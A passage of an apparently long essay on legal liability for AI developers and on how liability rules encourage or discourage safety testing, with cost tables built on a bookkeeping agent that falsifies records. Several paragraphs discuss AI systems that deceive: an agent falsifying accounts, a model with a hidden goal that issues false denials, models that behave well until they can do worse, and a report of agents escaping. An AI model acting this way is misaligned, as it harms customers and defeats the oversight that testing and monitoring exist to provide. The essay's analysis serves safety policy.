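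Deception is a particular problem for this plan, as Weil partly recognises, because a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do something much worse produces no near misses to punish. He accepts that if near misses are unlikely, governments may have to approve models before release, as the FDA approves drugs. Ramakrishnan also wants regulation before any harm occurs, partly because a developer facing ruinous claims might take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

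A model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would impose strict liability only for catastrophes, such as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The developer could not defend itself by claiming that the model "acted on its own". Ramakrishnan cites a California law that already bars that defence. The bill would spare victims a difficult dispute over evidence, but only for the losses that developers are least able to pay, since it excludes smaller losses that they could easily afford.

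### Who pays for the false books?

The answers below assume that no check available at release could have found the bookkeeping agent's falsifications and that the customer's contract does not specify who bears the loss.

| Rule | Who bears the customer's $5,000 loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | The customer, because releasing the agent was reasonable |
| Negligence with the malfunction inference | A jury decides, and the developer can still show that it was careful |
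| *Beshada* | The developer, if the court treats the agent as a product and allows claims for financial loss |
| *Feldman* | The customer, if the developer proves that nobody could have known |
| EU directive | The customer, because it excludes financial losses |
| Rhode Island bill | The customer, because it protects only non-users |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | The customer, because the losses are far too small |

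The customer recovers under very few of these rules. The Rhode Island bill might help a bank that had lent money based on her false accounts, since the bank never used the agent. She would do better under Logue's proposal in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, which would keep ordinary tort and fiduciary duties for financial AI but add strict liability for "execution failures". A falsified reconciliation looks like a failure to carry out a task rather than bad advice, so the developer would probably have to pay.

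There is a good practical case for that result. A $5,000 loss can hurt a small business badly, while the developer could cover all such losses by charging five cents more for each session. But the developer would not know the right price at the start. After 10,000 clean tests, the falsification rate could still have been as high as 3 in 10,000, which would cost $1.50 a session. This problem of insuring unknowable risks troubled the California judges. The problem would shrink after release if customers discovered false records and claimed compensation, because the developer would learn something about the true rate from each valid claim.

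## Does a "should have known" rule discourage testing?

A developer that measures how often its agent falsifies records can fix the flaw, warn its customers or charge enough to cover their losses. But it also creates a document that an injured customer could use as evidence against it, so a cautious executive might conclude that it is safer not to measure. Legal scholars have argued since the 1990s that American law gives companies good reason to think this way. A "should have known" rule ought to help, because it holds a company responsible for facts it avoided learning. Whether it helps in practice depends on what a customer can prove about a test the developer never ran.

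### How ignorance can pay

Ramakrishnan applies the argument to AI developers. Testing a product leaves records. If a test goes badly, an injured person can use the records to show that the product causes the kind of harm she suffered, which she may be unable to prove otherwise. She can also use them to show that the company knew of the danger, which can add punitive damages to an ordinary award. A company that skips the test creates neither kind of evidence. It also avoids the bad publicity that a bad result could bring even if nobody sues.

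The difficulty of proving causation can affect how a developer releases a model. If customers use the model on the developer's servers, the logs may contain evidence that it was involved in a cyberattack. Victims would find it much harder to trace an attack to a model that anyone can download. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a selfish reason to choose the riskier kind of release, although under negligence law they also have to consider whether a jury would find that choice unreasonable.

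The most detailed version of the argument concerns chemicals. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, cites a 1984 finding by the US National Research Council that about 80% of some 48,500 unregulated chemicals had no toxicity data. Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to one of them has to produce scientific evidence that it can cause cancer. If the manufacturer did no research, that evidence usually doesn't exist, and she loses. Science cannot supply some of the missing knowledge, such as exactly how results in mice apply to people, but the rest is missing because nobody paid for the studies. Courts make the injured person bear the consequences of both gaps.

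Wagner also compared 43 chemicals and found a very strong correlation (0.94) between the number of studies of exposed people and the number of published court cases. She takes this as a sign that research attracts lawsuits. The evidence is only suggestive, because she did not choose the chemicals at random and because lawsuits can also lead to research, as suits over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, did.

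The tobacco industry provides more direct evidence of motive. Givelber (2005), in *Pure Smoke*, reproduces an account of testimony by Helmut Wakeham, a senior researcher at Philip Morris. Lawyers asked him about a "gentleman's agreement" under which the cigarette companies did no biological research in their own laboratories. Wakeham acknowledged that he had written years earlier that the industry's scientists could have made a vital contribution on smoking and health, but had not been allowed to "because of the liability suit situation". Lawsuits were probably not the only reason, since the companies were also telling customers that nobody had proved smoking caused disease, and their own research could have undermined that claim. Givelber writes that direct evidence that liability makes products less safe "remains elusive".

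### The developer's choice in dollars

The bookkeeping developer can recompute 300,000 real sessions for $50,000. If it puts the chance of the flaw at 10%, it has a 9.5% chance of finding falsified records, and it would then have to pay $2 million for the monitoring check, so testing costs it an expected $240,000. The check would save customers $6 million, so skipping the test costs them an expected $570,000. The test is worth running for the developer and its customers combined, but the developer's own choice depends on how much of that $570,000 it expects to pay.

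| Rule | Developer's expected cost if it tests | If it does not test | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liable only with actual knowledge | $240,000 | $0 | Not testing |
| "Should have known", and customers recover 80% of the avoidable loss | $240,000 | $456,000 | Testing |
| The same, but customers recover 50% | $240,000 | $285,000 | Testing |
| The same, but customers recover 20% | $240,000 | $114,000 | Not testing |
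| Customers recover 50%, and finding the flaw adds an expected $1 million in punitive damages | $335,000 | $285,000 | Not testing |

The table assumes that a developer that tests and buys the check owes its customers nothing more, except for the punitive damages in the last row. It also leaves out the developer's reputation.

A "should have known" rule encourages testing more than a rule that requires actual knowledge. If only actual knowledge counts, the developer saves money by not testing. Wagner cites the legal economist Steven Shavell, who showed that a firm may then turn down information however cheap it is. Under a "should have known" rule, testing costs less than not testing once customers can expect to recover about 42% of the avoidable loss. Testing can still cost more if few customers could win their cases, or if the developer expects a jury to punish it for what it found. The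 punitive damages in the last row raise the break-even point to about 59%.

Strict liability would not solve the problem. Ramakrishnan points out that evidence of awareness could still lead to punitive damages. Evidence that the product caused the harm would hurt the company even more, because the injured person would need to prove little else.

### Why companies test anyway

Ignorance is also a risky strategy. A.H. Robins sold a contraceptive device, the Dalkon Shield, although its director of scientific development had written that the company had "inadequate support data from animal studies" on long-term safety. Robins's lawyers later argued that nobody had shown the device to be more harmful than similar ones. In one Kansas case, according to Justice Allegrucci's opinion, a jury awarded the plaintiff $1.7 million in compensatory damages and $7.5 million in punitive damages. Wagner reports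 that the evidence included studies that Robins had dropped or concealed when the results were bad, and hundreds of burned documents. So the company was at best partly ignorant, and the memo showed that it knew about the gap in its testing.

Leading AI developers don't behave like the tobacco companies either. Anthropic's risk report and OpenAI's account of its agents' escape both contain admissions that a plaintiff's lawyer could use. Rane is plainly mistaken in writing that the makers of the main commercial models publish no tests of how their models' behaviour could go wrong.

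Publishing can also help a developer in court. In its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI cited its public safety scorecard as evidence that GPT-4o had passed its tests. Developers have commercial reasons to test too, because businesses will stop paying for an agent once they notice it falsifying their accounts. Laws such as SB 53 also require some disclosure.

These reports are good evidence that fear of liability has not stopped testing, but poor evidence about tests that developers decided not to run, since outsiders would not normally hear about those. Liability may also affect what employees write down more than what they test. Wagner quotes a 1987 newspaper report on companies teaching their staff which documents "never to create in the first place". Givelber cites a similar concern in the car industry, that engineers avoid honest criticism of their own designs in case a lawyer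 later quotes it out of context. If a safety team runs every test but records only "passed", the team learns something, but its successors or a court would have little to examine.

### When a court can't tell what the test would have shown

The share of losses that customers recover depends partly on whether they discover that their books are false and whether they can prove what the missing test would have shown. This problem of proof differs from the one in Wagner's chemical cases, where the victim often cannot prove that the product made her ill. A bookkeeping customer can easily prove that the agent falsified her record, and if the developer kept the sessions, an expert can run the missing test on them.

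A model with a hidden goal, like the one that promoted Bird Labs, is much harder to deal with. Its reasons wouldn't appear in a bank statement, so an expert would need to examine the model itself. If the developer had deleted the model and its logs, nobody could say what a probe would have found, and the customer's expected recovery might be close to zero. A developer could then reduce its liability by deleting models and logs.

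The Future of Life Institute's model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would address this problem through record-keeping. The bill, which is separate from the institute's proposal on catastrophes, would treat the most capable models as products and require developers to keep logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years after release. If they could not produce the records, the court could assume that the missing material would have counted against them, which would make deletion much less attractive. The bill does not expressly mention keeping a copy of the model, though a copy might be more useful than the records because an expert could run a new test on it.

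*When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner 2022) builds on Alexandra Lahav's idea of a "knowledge remedy" and suggests using tort law to produce the missing research. This could work unusually well for AI. A court might order the developer to recompute 300,000 sessions at a cost of $50,000, whereas a study of cancer in exposed workers could take decades.

Testing a model after the event can also be unfair to the developer. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes, for example, did much better on one model once the researchers had shown that model an example of the behaviour it was hiding. An expert who already knows about a deception has the same advantage. The court should ask what a careful developer would have found without that knowledge.

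### Penalties for not testing

In 1997, Wagner proposed shifting the burden of proof. A plaintiff would have to show that the manufacturer had not done minimal testing, that she had been exposed to the product in normal or foreseeable use, and that it might have caused her serious harm. The court would then presume that the product caused the harm unless the manufacturer proved otherwise. Minimal testing might mean only one or two short laboratory studies, ideally chosen by a panel of scientists. Companies would have five to ten years to prepare.

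In *Causation in Government Regulation and Toxic Torts*, Pierce describes a similar proposal by Margaret Berger, also from 1997. Berger would hold a company liable if it had not adequately tested a substance or warned of its effects, unless it could prove that the substance had not caused the injury. Managers, directors and shareholders would face unlimited personal liability.

Pierce accepts that the existing rules discourage testing but thinks the two proposed remedies would be worse. Coffee and orange juice contain natural substances that cause cancer in animals, so a man with cancer could sue the companies that sold him those drinks. The companies would struggle to prove that the drinks were harmless, so the case would depend on whether they had tested enough. By Pierce's figures, enough testing could mean a screening test for under $10,000 or the $231 million it cost on average to develop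 and test a new drug. He argues that courts already make many mistakes about whether testing was adequate, and that these mistakes would decide cases under either proposal, whereas now they rarely matter because most plaintiffs cannot prove causation.

His objection is weak for the bookkeeping agent, because comparing accounts with bank statements is an obvious minimum. It is much stronger for hidden goals. If a panel required one probe test, the developer could meet the requirement by running it through a free account and learn almost nothing, because the probe might catch only 2% of the Bird Labs model's false denials.

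Rane's proposal has the same weakness. She would have courts presume that AI behaves less predictably than people, and that it should not make decisions that could seriously harm anyone. A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing a detailed account of how its model fails or deceives users, and by having independent testers try it on a representative sample of real uses. The developer would also have to let others verify the data and code, confidentially if necessary, and get a new review before selling the model for a different purpose.

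This would give developers a strong reason to test and publish. But an independent tester who examined 10,000 representative bookkeeping sessions would find no falsified records about 90% of the time, so the developer might rebut the presumption with a test that was unlikely to find the flaw. To prevent this, a court could ask how rare a deception the test could have detected. Rane's second presumption also seems too broad. It would discourage a hospital from using an agent that made fewer prescribing errors than its staff until the developer had assembled all this evidence.

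The Future of Life Institute's bill is more flexible. A model could be defective if its developer "knew or should have known of a risk of harm" and gave no adequate warning. A court would consider whether the testers had enough independence, time and access, and whether the developer repeated its tests after changing the model. Complying with regulations or the state of the art would not be enough to escape liability. Developers would know what a court will consider, but not how much testing is enough. The bill also offers no protection for unfavourable results and requires developers to keep records of any decision to release a model despite known risks. It would therefore increase the legal risk of careful testing as well as of neglect. Customers who lost only money might gain nothing, because the bill leaves most existing product liability doctrine in place.

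Ramakrishnan considers making developers pay extra damages if they injured someone and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. If those damages doubled the bookkeeping customers' awards, the developer would find it cheaper to test once customers could recover about 21% of their avoidable losses, half the earlier figure. After a catastrophe, a legislature could also penalise a developer for omitting a precaution that a comparable developer had used. That would give companies a reason to match one another's precautions, but the penalty would not apply if they had all agreed to omit one, under a "gentleman's agreement" like the tobacco companies'.

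### Protection for companies that test

Lawmakers could instead reduce the legal risk that testing creates for developers. Wagner proposed immunity for manufacturers that ran a comprehensive set of tests and found their products safe. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would offer protection on easier terms. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), it would shield developers that published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill covers models trained with more than $100 million of computing and harms such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage.

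The bill would give developers a reason to publish, but it would largely remove "should have known" from the cases it covers, because a careless developer could keep its protection. Recklessness requires awareness, so a developer that tested thoroughly, found a 5% chance of disaster and released the model anyway might lose its protection, while one that ran superficial tests and reported them accurately might keep it. Unless the required reports had to meet a demanding testing standard, the bill would restore much of the reward for ignorance in the cases with the most at stake.

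OpenAI supported SB 3444 in April 2026, arguing that it addressed the most serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. The company also wanted a single federal framework, and the bill would stop applying if Congress passed an overlapping law. Tech Newsday reported that Congress had not established any framework for liability after an AI disaster.

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, makes a broader case against expanding liability in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. He points out that many American innovations, including COVID vaccines and commercial rockets, developed with some protection from lawsuits. He fears that large and unpredictable damage awards could stop the growth of software. He also doubts that liability does much to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend not to think about such extreme losses. But he does not think developers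 can simply defend the status quo, because judges can expand liability without new legislation.

He suggests a safe harbour as one compromise. Companies or a standards body would agree on best practices, and a developer that followed them would be protected from lawsuits. A developer could also do something else and rely on insurance. This would answer Pierce's objection, because judges would no longer have to decide for themselves how much testing is enough. But the standard would be difficult to keep current. A safe harbour written in June 2026 might have excluded probes as unreliable, and by October it would have been protecting developers that ignored much better probes.

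Ball prefers a more ambitious approach, in which AI systems would negotiate contracts that divide the risk between developer and business customer, and the developer would be protected from tort claims in return. The bookkeeping customer might well do better under such a contract than in court. A bank that relied on her false accounts would not be a party to the negotiation, though Ball says the contracts could provide for outsiders.

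A narrower protection would only limit how plaintiffs can use evidence. Courts already bar plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove negligence, so that owners are not afraid to fix a dangerous staircase, and Givelber cites a proposal to extend similar protection to research that anticipates accidents. If courts barred plaintiffs from using good-faith test results to obtain punitive damages, the bookkeeping developer's break-even point would fall from 59% back to 42%. But the results may also be the victim's best evidence, and a company that finds a dangerous flaw and hides it deserves no protection, so it would make sense to protect only developers that disclosed the finding promptly and acted on it.

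### Evaluation that a developer can't refuse

Ramakrishnan doubts that any adjustment to liability can fully overcome the incentive to stay ignorant. In 2024 he argued in a newspaper article that tort law was the best way to regulate AI because it was too early for detailed rules. By 2026 he had concluded that highly dangerous capabilities were emerging and that the law should require developers to investigate their risks and empower government officials or independent firms to check the work.

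The chemical data support him. Drugs and pesticides generally needed testing and approval before sale, while most other industrial chemicals did not. The National Research Council found no toxicity information for 25% of drugs and drug ingredients, 38% of pesticides and pesticide ingredients, and 76% to 82% of the unregulated chemicals. Compulsory testing left large gaps, but it produced far more information than the market and the courts did.

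Outside evaluators can have conflicts of interest. Ramakrishnan notes that they depend on the leading laboratories for access to models and that many may still own shares in them. Wijk and colleagues' worry about discouraging future invitations shows that even unpaid investigators feel pressure from this dependence. A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure, especially if a regulator chose the evaluator. The developer could still influence the results by choosing which versions and records to hand over, unless the law covered those too.

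Compulsory evaluation would probably also concentrate on catastrophes, as SB 53 does. An evaluator testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons would have no reason to check a small business's ledger against its bank statement. Where the risk is an ordinary loss, the developer would still decide whether to test, and its decision would still depend on what a customer could prove afterwards.
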